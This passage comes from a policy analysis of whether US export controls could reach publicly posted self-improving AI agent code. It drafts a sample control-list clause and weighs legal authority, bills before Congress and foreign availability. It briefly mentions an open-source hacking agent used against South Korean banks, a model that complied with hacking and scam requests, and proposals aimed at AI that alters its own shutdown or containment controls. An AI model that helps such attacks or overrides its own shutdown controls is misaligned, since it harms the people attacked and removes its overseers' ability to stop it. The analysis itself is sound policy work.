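All of these methods require Commerce to know about the release in time. It knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch. A small open-source project might give no warning. Section 744.22(b) also lets BIS give notice in the Federal Register, which could reach many developers at once. But BIS would have to describe the software before anyone had seen it.

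Once the company has posted the files with no limits on redistribution, a letter under § 744.22 can no longer control them. Officials could ask the company to take the files down, as the State Department did with the Liberator, but anyone who had downloaded them would be free to share their copies. Even a valid letter would bind only the company that received it. A letter could still control the company's unpublished work, including private improvements to the model and later versions of the agent.

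A self-improving agent would make those later versions harder to control. Lutnick identified the Anthropic models by name, but a loop that rewrites its own code can produce dozens of programs in a few days. Commerce would have to decide whether a letter about one version also covered the versions derived from it, and describe them clearly enough for the company to comply. If the loop posted each successful version automatically, the company would have to switch off uploads as soon as the letter arrived, because any version already posted would be public.

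## What would a rule on public self-improving agent code have to contain?

No government appears to have adopted an export control aimed at public self-improving agent code, and BIS has not proposed one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that BIS's main technology rule of 2026 concerned Chinese developers who rent US computing power overseas, countries with a high risk of chip diversion, and foreign chip factories.

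China has come closest to such a rule. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including agents. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Until the ministries adopt a final list, companies must register before they export anything on the draft.

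China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) told reporters that a company releasing a listed AI technology as open source would get a licence automatically, more or less as soon as it reported the release. The company would have to tell the government before the release, but the government would not normally refuse. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state media said on October 22 that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly.

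A US rule would need a control list entry that describes the code, an exception to the exclusion for published software, a legal basis, and a requirement for developers. The sample rule below is for analysis, and no agency has proposed it.

### A list entry for a short program

Without an entry on the Commerce Control List, most agent code would stay in EAR99 and could be exported almost anywhere without a licence. The entry would have to describe the code clearly enough for developers to tell whether it covered theirs.

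The threshold that BIS used for model weights, 10²⁶ training operations, cannot be applied to agent code, because agent code is not trained. If BIS instead counted the operations needed to run the self-improvement loop, the total would depend on how many rounds each user runs, which the developer cannot know when posting the code. If BIS counted the operations used to produce the posted version, the total for the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting code would be very small, even though that code contains the whole procedure a user needs to repeat the search.

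That leaves limits based on what the code does. China's draft has some for agents, which Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes. An agent technology that met any one of these would need permission:

- It breaks a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 percent success on the steps.
- It coordinates at least 60 agents at once, within set limits on time and consistency.
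- It supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeeds as often when it combines several.

These limits measure how capable an agent is, not whether it improves itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with two tools and its agents do not work as a team, so it would not meet the second and third limits. The same code might meet the first limit with a strong model but not with a weak one.

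**The ability to change its own code** is the simplest alternative, but it is far too broad, because almost any coding agent can edit its own program if it has access to the files.

**A measured gain** would be more selective. Suppose the entry covered any program that raised an agent's benchmark score by at least 20 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench but only 16.5 on Polyglot, so whether the entry covered it would depend on the benchmark. A program would also fall outside the entry if it started with a model that already scored 85 percent, because it could gain at most 15 points.

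BIS could avoid that ceiling by measuring the percentage fall in the failure rate. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine cut failures from 80 to 50 percent of tasks, a fall of 37.5 percent. On Polyglot, the fall was about 19 percent. The results still differ by a factor of two. A developer would also have to pay for a full run before finding out whether the entry applied.

It seems most workable to limit the entry to software that performs a complete cycle, meaning that it has a model change an agent, tests the changed version automatically, and uses the scores to choose what to change next. A developer can check for these steps by reading the code. BIS limited its 2020 control on geospatial software in the same way, by covering only software that had all four specified functions.

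The entry would still need careful wording. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agents but not the outer program that picks parent agents and keeps the archive, so an entry limited to programs that change "themselves" might miss it. An exemption for loops in which a person approves each change would be easy to abuse, since a developer could add an approval button that users could delete. BIS could address this by adding the words "or can easily be modified", but the entry would then cover most ordinary coding agents, because anyone can turn one into a self-improving loop with a short script.

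Rhodium Group describes AI's role in building better AI as a spectrum, from writing routine code to building successor models without human help. Any control list entry will therefore draw a somewhat arbitrary line. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has to draw it clearly, because ECRA requires its rules to be transparent and predictable, as the bureau noted in the preamble to the AI diffusion rule.

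### Changes to the exclusions for publication and research

A list entry alone would not affect posted code, because the EAR do not cover published code even if it is listed. BIS would have to add an exception to § 734.7, as it did in § 734.7(c) for gun-making files.

The gun clause covers files that are "ready for insertion" into a machine. Agent code written in Python is ready to run as soon as someone downloads it, but it does nothing useful until the user connects it to a model. An exception for agents would have to state that the code counts as ready even without a model. Otherwise, a developer could argue that it was not.

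If BIS restricted only internet posting, as the gun clause does, a researcher could still print the code in a book or hand it out at an open conference. A short program is easy to scan or retype, as volunteers showed with the much longer PGP. BIS could restrict these routes too, but it would then be requiring licenses for books and conference papers, where its legal position is weakest. The sample rule leaves both routes open.

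Because § 734.8 excludes fundamental research, a university team that intended to publish its new loop could send it privately to a laboratory in Beijing but would be subject to the new rule if it posted the same files. BIS could fix this by removing the code from § 734.8, but a professor might then need a licence to show source code to a Chinese student in their own laboratory, because that would be a deemed export.

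BIS would do better to keep the exclusion for private sharing and state that it does not exempt public postings from the new duty. BIS would also have to say that this duty does not count as a national security restriction that the researchers have "accepted", since accepting one can make them lose the exclusion. This leaves a gap for private sharing, but a wider rule would burden every university group that works on agents.

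### The legal authority

ECRA gives Commerce general power over software exports, and BIS could use it for both the list entry and the exception. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4811(11), Commerce may use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" that Congress set. Those include maintaining US technological leadership and concentrating controls on core technologies that could pose a serious threat to national security. A developer could argue that a rule that pushed agent research abroad would fail the leadership objective, though ECRA's limits on judicial review would make that argument hard to pursue in court.

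Congress added a special procedure for emerging technologies in 50 U.S.C. § 4817. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies must first identify technologies that are "essential to the national security", using public and classified information and allowing public comment. They must also consider foreign development, the effect on US research and the likely effectiveness of controls, but § 4817 does not require a formal finding on any of these. Commerce could therefore control agent code even if it expected some harm to US research. It would have the most trouble showing that controls would be effective for code that anyone can copy, and weak answers on the public record could hurt the government in a later First Amendment case.

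Section 4817 also refers only to "technology", while ECRA elsewhere treats software and technology as different kinds of item, so a developer could argue that the section does not cover programs. Commerce would reply that "emerging technology" has its ordinary, wider meaning, which seems the more natural reading.

After identifying a technology, the government must propose the control to the relevant international groups. If a group does not adopt the control within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it unilaterally.

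**Emergency powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, might be quicker because the government can act without an interagency study or a comment period once the President has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat.

But IEEPA does not let the President restrict exports of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable calls this limit the Berman Amendment. The amendment covers items such as publications, films and CD-ROMs. Source code that a researcher posts for others to read has a strong claim to the same protection, while compiled programs and model weights have a weaker one.

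In 2020 two federal trial judges blocked parts of a Commerce Department ban on TikTok under IEEPA, partly because it would have indirectly restricted the videos and messages that users shared. The decisions concerned what people sent through the app rather than the app's own code, so they help a code publisher only by analogy. The government could also point to an exception in the Berman Amendment for material controlled under parts of the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed most of that Act in 2018, so it is unclear how far the exception now reaches.

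Section 4817 has the same weakness, because it incorporates IEEPA's limit. BIS would therefore do better to rely on ECRA's general power, which has no such limit. BIS could still follow the § 4817 procedure voluntarily, since the study and the public comments would help it defend the rule.

### Licence, notice or delay

A licence requirement would give the government the most control. But BIS normally refuses licences to post gun files, and if it did the same for agents, the requirement would amount to a ban. A licence requirement would also be the option most open to challenge as a prior restraint.

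Under a notice duty, the developer would send BIS a copy of the code and could publish it immediately, much as § 742.15(b) provides for some encryption code. Government researchers could then connect the code to a strong model and observe how the resulting agent behaved. They could warn other agencies or prepare defences, but could not recall the code. China's automatic licence for open-source releases would probably work much the same way.

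If BIS required a copy of the code some time before posting, for example 14 days, officials could test it before the public got it. If the tests went badly, BIS would presumably want to stop the release, which would require a licence requirement or an is-informed letter. A delay alone would still give the government time to prepare, but adding the power to refuse release would make the rule a licensing system, with the same safeguards needed in court.

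A delay is more awkward for self-improving code. If a project posts each successful version automatically and every version has to wait 14 days, the public copy will always be two weeks behind the private one. The developer might also have to send dozens of notices a month. BIS could require a new notice only when the improvement cycle changes, just as the encryption rule requires one only when the cryptographic functions change. That would work for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose selection rules are fixed, but less well for Hyperagents, which can alter its own improvement procedure.

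Section 4817 also limits the choice. For any technology it controls under that section, Commerce must at least require a licence for exports to embargoed countries, including those under only an arms embargo, such as China. A rule that only required notice of worldwide posting would not meet that requirement. But the section lets Commerce write regulatory exceptions, so BIS could require a licence and then exempt anyone who had sent the notice.

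### A sample clause

The list entry might read as follows, with 4D09X as an invented number:

> **4D09X** "Software" that performs all of the following in a repeated cycle:
>
> a. uses a machine-learning model to write changes to the code, prompts or tools of an agent that runs on that model, or to the code that trains a successor to that model;
>
> b. runs the changed version and scores it with an automated test; and
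>
> c. uses the scores to select versions for further change.

BIS would then add a paragraph to § 734.7:

> (d) "Software" controlled under ECCN 4D09X remains subject to the EAR if a person first posts it on the internet after [date] in a form ready for use with a machine-learning model, whether or not the person supplies the model. This paragraph does not apply if that person sent BIS a copy [by the time of posting] [at least 14 days before posting].

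The brackets in the last sentence mark the choice between notice and delay. If BIS deleted that sentence, the clause would impose a licence requirement, provided the new entry required a licence for every country. BIS would also have to mention paragraph (d) in the opening words of § 734.7(a), which now refer only to the exceptions for encryption and guns.

The starting date exempts code that is already public, as China's draft does. Without it, everyone hosting an old copy of a self-improving agent could become subject to the rule when it took effect.

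### The clause applied to existing software

The clause would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, as intended, if it were still unreleased. Its agents use a language model to rewrite their own code, which meets part (a). The program tests each new agent on coding tasks, which meets part (b), and favours high scorers when it picks the next parent, which meets part (c). Users have to supply a model, but paragraph (d) makes that irrelevant.

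An entry for code that scores and selects new versions of itself would not cover the best agent this loop found if the developers posted that agent without the loop. Yet the agent's improvements work with other models, so the rule would miss a file that carries much of the benefit. BIS could extend the entry to agents that a loop had produced, but nobody can reliably tell from a program's text how it was developed, and the developer could describe the same features as ordinary engineering.

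The clause would probably also not cover Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools during a task, unless the agent also scored different versions and chose among them.

A general agent framework, such as LangChain, is a library for connecting models to tools, memory and other programs. A framework with only those parts does not complete the cycle, so the clause does not cover it. Covering it would be a serious error, because companies use these frameworks for ordinary work such as answering customers. But a programmer could build a self-improving agent from one by adding the scoring and selection steps.

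Some frameworks already include those steps for another purpose. DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford, can have a language model write new prompts, test them on examples and continue from the best ones. A company might use it to make a customer-service agent more accurate. The sample entry mentions prompts, so it could wrongly cover DSPy. BIS could delete that word, but then a developer could avoid the rule by putting most of an agent's instructions into prompts and letting the loop rewrite only those.

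A hyperparameter search tool such as Optuna automates a routine part of machine learning. It chooses settings that a person would otherwise choose before training, such as how much the model adjusts after each example. The tool trains a model with several combinations of settings, scores the results and uses them to choose the next combination, so it meets parts (b) and (c).

Many search tools fit a small statistical model to past results and use it to suggest the next settings. The entry would catch these tools if it covered any machine-learning model that changed a training program. Only the words "a successor to that model" in part (a) exclude them, because the statistical model helps to train a different model, not its own replacement. If a user asked a language model to rewrite the script for its own further training, the combined system could fall under the entry.

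| Project | "Can change its own code" | Sample clause | Is the clause's result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Caught | Caught | Yes |
| Its best agent, posted alone | Caught | Missed | Doubtful, because the gains go with it |
| General agent framework | Often caught | Missed | Mostly, though users can add a loop |
| Framework with a prompt optimiser | Often caught | Probably caught | No |
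| Hyperparameter search tool | Missed | Missed | Yes |

The sample clause is much better than the simpler test at excluding ordinary software, but a developer could evade it by publishing the code that writes changes and the code that scores them in separate repositories, leaving users to combine the two. BIS could treat the repositories as one program if the same developer clearly meant them to work together, but not if unrelated developers had written them independently.

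The entry controls software but not the information needed to write it. A research paper could still describe the whole cycle, and a capable coding model could turn that description into a working program. BIS could add a matching technology entry to cover the description, but that would mean controlling scientific papers.

### Does code still matter little without weights?

BIS did not control agent code in January 2025 because it thought the code had little value without trained weights and that others could often find or reconstruct it.

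The need for weights is no longer much of an obstacle, because someone who downloads a self-improving agent can now also download a strong model to run it. According to Rong, DeepSeek has posted the complete weights of V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that ranks among the world's ten best, under a licence that lets people reuse them freely. The open versions of two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters each.

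It is less clear how much the agent code would add to such a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came mainly from experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Newer models may write better changes, but they may also need less help from the program around them. A fair test would compare an open-weight model's results with and without the self-improvement loop, using the same amount of computation. If the model did much better with the loop, BIS would have good evidence that public agent code matters independently of the weights.

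The argument that others can reconstruct the code has probably grown stronger, because a model good enough to improve an agent can also help someone write the improvement loop. Keeping one repository offline therefore denies a skilled foreign team less than it would have in 2025. But better open models have also made agent code more useful to the people who download it.

The loop also needs computing power for every round of changes and tests, so BIS's existing controls on chips and rented computing may slow a large foreign self-improvement project more than a control on the program would.

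### What Congress has proposed

Bills on AI exports and self-improvement approach the problem in different ways, and none contains a clause like the one above.

The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act of 2024 would have expanded Commerce's authority under ECRA over AI systems that posed national security risks and let it regulate what US persons did in connection with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill would have made some AI controls easier to defend, but BIS would still have had to write a list entry and amend § 734.7 before it could control posted agent code.

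**Senator Josh Hawley's bill** of January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would ban AI technology exports to China, AI technology imports from China, and much joint research. It has not become law. The bill would not need a technical threshold, because it covers AI in general. But it does not make clear whether posting code on a public website counts as exporting it to China. If it does, the ban could cover almost every open-source AI project in the United States, including the hyperparameter tool.

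Another 2025 bill, S. 2938, deals with publication more directly. Its text on congress.wiki defines deploying an advanced AI system to include releasing it as open source. Developers would have to put such systems through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. But the bill uses a computing threshold to decide which systems count as advanced, so it would not cover a short agent program by itself.

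**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, goes furthest. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bans and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It mentions export controls only as one of several policies for stopping superintelligence abroad.

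The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to modify their own functions, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, so an American might break the law just by downloading one.

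The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has both traits once someone connects it to a model. It is less clear whether the bare code does, since it cannot do anything without a model. If the ban did cover the code, the code's status under the EAR would hardly matter, because Americans could not lawfully keep it even in the United States.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. It also points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate AI research, which would make those models illegal. The second objection is persuasive because the word "greatly" in the bill applies only to accelerating research, not to automating it. The sponsors might answer that they intend to stop current frontier development, but the wording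 would also cover far smaller projects.

The bill and the 2025 bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Casar has called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. The definition would matter even more in a short bill, because the bill would contain little else.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned another ban. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that it would apply to models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until a federal agency approved the activity. The part about shutdown controls suggests a narrower test than the sample clause, because it covers dangerous changes but not better editing tools. But a developer would struggle to certify in advance that a loop that can rewrite any of its code will never change those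 controls. Khanna would also ask the administration for targeted export controls.

The bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill would not restrict publication. The centre could ask developers for internal figures, and federal pre-release evaluations of models would have to test this ability. Those tests would measure frontier models, not public agent code, but BIS could adapt them to measure how much a given agent loop adds to a given model's ability.

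## Would a US rule work when the code is available elsewhere?

US export controls bind people in the United States and items with some connection to it, so a rule on agent code would achieve little if foreigners could get equally good code elsewhere. Under Part 768 of the EAR, foreign availability exists when buyers can in fact get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. Quantity hardly matters for software, because one copy can supply everyone. Comparable quality is much harder to judge, as the arguments over encryption showed.

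### The encryption surveys

In 1993 Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, began counting foreign encryption products for a software trade association. By December 1997 its list had 656 products from 29 countries. Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, David Balenson and colleagues updated the list in June 1999, in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. They found 805 products from 35 countries. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES, the ageing US standard.

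These are the best figures on the foreign supply of encryption at the time, but they don't show how many people used each product. The researchers relied heavily on manufacturers' descriptions of their own products, and a program can use a strong cipher so badly that an expert can break it. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and US products to be of comparable quality on average. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, was less favorable and found that some foreign products did not give the protection they advertised. Both sides had a stake in the findings, since Balenson's employer sold PGP and the NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

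It is also unclear how much of this foreign industry would have existed if US companies had been free to sell strong encryption abroad. The US rules may have led to some of the 149 products added between the last two counts.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, looked at the problem more broadly in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Most of the 16 members of its committee had security clearances and received secret briefings. The committee distinguished stand-alone encryption programs, which foreigners could already get, from encryption built into popular software such as word processors and email programs. US companies dominated the market for such software, and the committee thought export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption by keeping it out of those products. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually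 but not abolishing them, partly to give intelligence agencies time to adapt.

The surveys show that a foreign government or company that wanted strong encryption could find it. The controls could still have limited its use, because most people use whatever comes with their software and never look for a separate program. That effect depended on a few US companies selling the products that nearly everyone used. People who use a file from a public repository are not tied to it in the same way.

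### Where AI software comes from now

Most of the best open-weight models come from China. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable in September. Open models are still slightly behind the best closed ones. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills.

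A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published on November 20, points to a similar gap. According to the two Republican chairmen, an American AI developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

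Zhipu was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy US chips and software, but it does not stop Zhipu from publishing its own work or anyone else from downloading that work.

American companies use these models too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees also examined DoorDash and Anysphere, developer of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees concluded that such use was already widespread but hard to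 track, because a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product.

This is good evidence that the models are available in fact and good enough for ordinary business. It is weaker evidence that they match the best American models, because the companies also chose them for being cheap and easy to customise.

The chairmen raise a more serious doubt about whether this foreign supply is independent. They found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities distilled from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If that is right, better policing of accounts on American services might slow the next Chinese models, but it would not affect the ones people have already downloaded.

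**Agent projects** come from more countries than the leading open-weight models do. Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. AutoGPT, one of the first popular agent programs, began in Britain. MetaGPT, which organises several agents into a team, began in China. Live-SWE-Agent came from the University of Illinois.

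A US rule would clearly reach the Illinois team. It might also reach a Canadian team that posted on GitHub, because software on servers in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. But the Canadians could upload the same files to a server in Toronto, and an American could still download them.

The House report describes a case in which a US rule on agent code would probably have made no difference. Over several days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking agent developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Both the agent code and the model came from outside the United States.

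### How other governments treat public software

According to ECRA, unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. The usual remedy is to persuade other supplier countries to adopt the same control, but the main international agreements exclude publicly available software, much as the EAR do.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan and Russia, but not China. Its members agree on common lists of items to control, and each writes its own law. The dual-use list's General Software Note exempts software "in the public domain", a term the list defines much as the EAR define "published". A separate General Technology Note exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research.

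The Software Note exempts both public-domain software and ordinary retail software from control, but only the public-domain exemption applies to encryption. The United States therefore went further than the agreed list required when it controlled published encryption code in the 1990s.

To control public agent code through Wassenaar, its members would have to add an entry and make an exception to the note. They decide by consensus, so Russia could block the change. Even if adopted, the change would not bind China.

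**The European Union** copies both notes into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, which binds all 27 members. The regulation counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so posting a listed program on a public website could be an export if the program was not already public. The wording leaves some doubt about this, as it does in the United States.

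A Dutch court resolved that doubt against a researcher. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. He applied under protest, received the licence and then sued. In 2013 a court in Haarlem held that neither the public-domain exemption nor the basic-research exemption applied. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 because Fouchier no longer had an interest in the case once he had his licence. European law may therefore protect a first publication less than the American rules do, though only for items on the control list.

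China's October 2026 draft would exempt technology that is already public and make licences for open-source releases nearly automatic. It followed months of uncertainty. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted that Xi Jinping, in a speech that month, had called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded that the government had not decided how to balance the two.

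The draft favours openness for now, but advance notice of each listed release would make it easier for the ministry to tighten the policy later. China has commercial reasons to keep releasing models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach to Huawei's in telecoms, with Chinese companies giving away the weights and selling related products and services. But the House report notes that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

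The foreign supply of new models could therefore shrink without any action by the US government, though the Chinese government cannot withdraw the models it has already let its companies publish. If the US adopts or abandons a rule because of today's Chinese releases, that decision might look mistaken in two years.

### The dispute over open releases

The Trump administration has generally opposed export controls on open models. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios recalled that Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier and suggested that the administration opposed such controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

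By July 2026 a ban on Chinese models seemed possible, and much of the American technology industry came out against restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues against a ban, because attackers will have advanced models anyway and defenders need comparable ones to find and fix weaknesses. It adds that outsiders can examine an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways nobody else can detect. The letter also lists "self-improving models" among the things companies can build and own if weights are open.

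Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first 25 signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only major American laboratory that had not signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon. LangChain and Sakana AI also signed, as did DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation.

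The signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, cloud companies rent them servers, and start-ups save money by using open models. Google and OpenAI could support the letter without publishing the weights of their best models. The number of signatures therefore adds little evidence for the argument about defenders, though that argument may still be right.

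Constantin notes that Anthropic made much the same argument in June, when it objected that other models could do what the government feared from Fable 5. The two positions are less inconsistent than they look. Anthropic can add a filter to a hosted model overnight or switch the model off, and it did both with Fable 5, but it can't do either to weights that people have downloaded.

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues for tighter limits, saying that a government safety review means little unless models that fail it become illegal, whether their weights are open or closed. The essay quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files. It compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

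As the comparison with guns shows, a law can be useful even if some people break it. But a single foreign copy of a program can supply everyone who wants it, whereas each criminal needs a separate gun. The essay's position is stronger for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. A ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model, which would be a real obstacle for many users. The position is weaker for agent code, which runs on an ordinary laptop and can call a model hosted anywhere.

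CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, focuses on Chinese models and reports that in a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That is a good reason to test Chinese models before using them in a bank or a power company. It gives less support to an export control on American code, which would not make the DeepSeek model any less available.

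### Controlling an input instead of the code

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints".

The existing rules suggest where a US rule might still work. Commerce has the clearest authority over weights and code that a developer has not yet published, particularly when the developer sends them privately to a foreign company. It can restrict what US persons do for foreign military-intelligence services even if all the software is public. American companies can watch their hosted models for large-scale distillation. Training a strong model also takes many advanced chips, most of which depend on US technology.

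BIS chose the last of these in its November 2026 rule on remote computing, which also repealed the diffusion framework. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the aim as preventing such rentals from getting around the existing restrictions.

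A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

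Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or several linked ones. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For 16-bit numbers, the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, about what 760 Nvidia H100 chips can do.

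Training usually runs well below the hardware's theoretical speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a customer just below the threshold could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The customer would need more than ten years to reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶, but could train an efficient trillion-parameter model, which takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, in just under a year. Using several separate contracts in unlinked data centres would shorten the time.

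Restricting computing power has clear advantages over restricting code. Chips are expensive physical objects from a few manufacturers, and a data centre has to know its customers to bill them. BIS also avoids most of the First Amendment problem, since it does not tell anyone what to publish, and it does not have to define self-improvement.

But the rule works much better against training than against agents. A self-improvement loop that does not change the model's weights needs only enough computing to run the model and test the results. For a project the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a few servers would be enough, which is far below the threshold. Because the rule concerns overseas data centres, it also does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

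Critics doubt that limits on computing will hold even for training. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls have reduced the computing available to Chinese companies, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open models, partly by using more efficient methods. Gupta and Reddie, in *The LLM Mirage* (2025), think it is a mistake to assume that national security risks grow in proportion to the computing used for training. According to CNAS, Chinese developers have also smuggled chips. These are reasons to expect that controls will delay Chinese developers rather than stop them, and BIS may be unable to achieve more than that.

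### What a delay would be worth

An August 2026 essay in Just Security argues that export controls in general may gain time and complicate an adversary's progress, but can no longer determine who leads in AI when people around the world publish and adapt open models. The time gained can still be valuable, because a few months' warning of a model that finds software flaws would let software makers repair many of those flaws first.

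The delay a US rule could cause depends on what it stopped. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the delay for a skilled foreign team.

| American release that a rule stops | Nearest foreign substitute | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model better than any open one | None yet | Months, perhaps four to seven for cyber skills |
| Weights of a model weaker than the best Chinese open one | A free download | None |
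| A self-improvement loop that a paper describes | The team's own version | Days or weeks |
| A private method that no paper describes | Independent discovery | Unknown |

A rule would bring the most benefit in the first row, but American companies rarely publish their best weights, so it would seldom block a release. Most American open releases today probably belong in the second row. The third row covers most public agent research, which a team can reproduce quickly with help from a coding model. The fourth row matters for private exports, which BIS could control without changing § 734.7.

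Partial coverage could still reduce some misuse by less skilled users, since a petty criminal is more likely than a foreign intelligence service to give up if a program is hard to find. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Making a program harder to use helps a good deal against amateurs, unless they can easily find another free version, as the attacker in South Korea seems to have done.

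*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay from Foreign Policy In Focus, treats the withdrawal of the June directive as a sign of how hard it is to restrict one company's model when others offer similar abilities. That difficulty may have contributed to the withdrawal, but Commerce also got a new filter and several promises from Anthropic before it lifted the directive, so the episode is poor evidence that the pressure failed.

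Any gain from delay has to be weighed against the harm to people who would use the code well. Another essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access and slow American research without much reducing foreign risks. A university group in Ohio could not simply post its agent for others to test. A hospital's security team might have to wait for a tool that the people attacking the hospital had already downloaded from a Chinese site. Researchers who wanted to publish freely could move their projects to Canada or Japan, and the United States would lose both the code and the chance to learn about it early.

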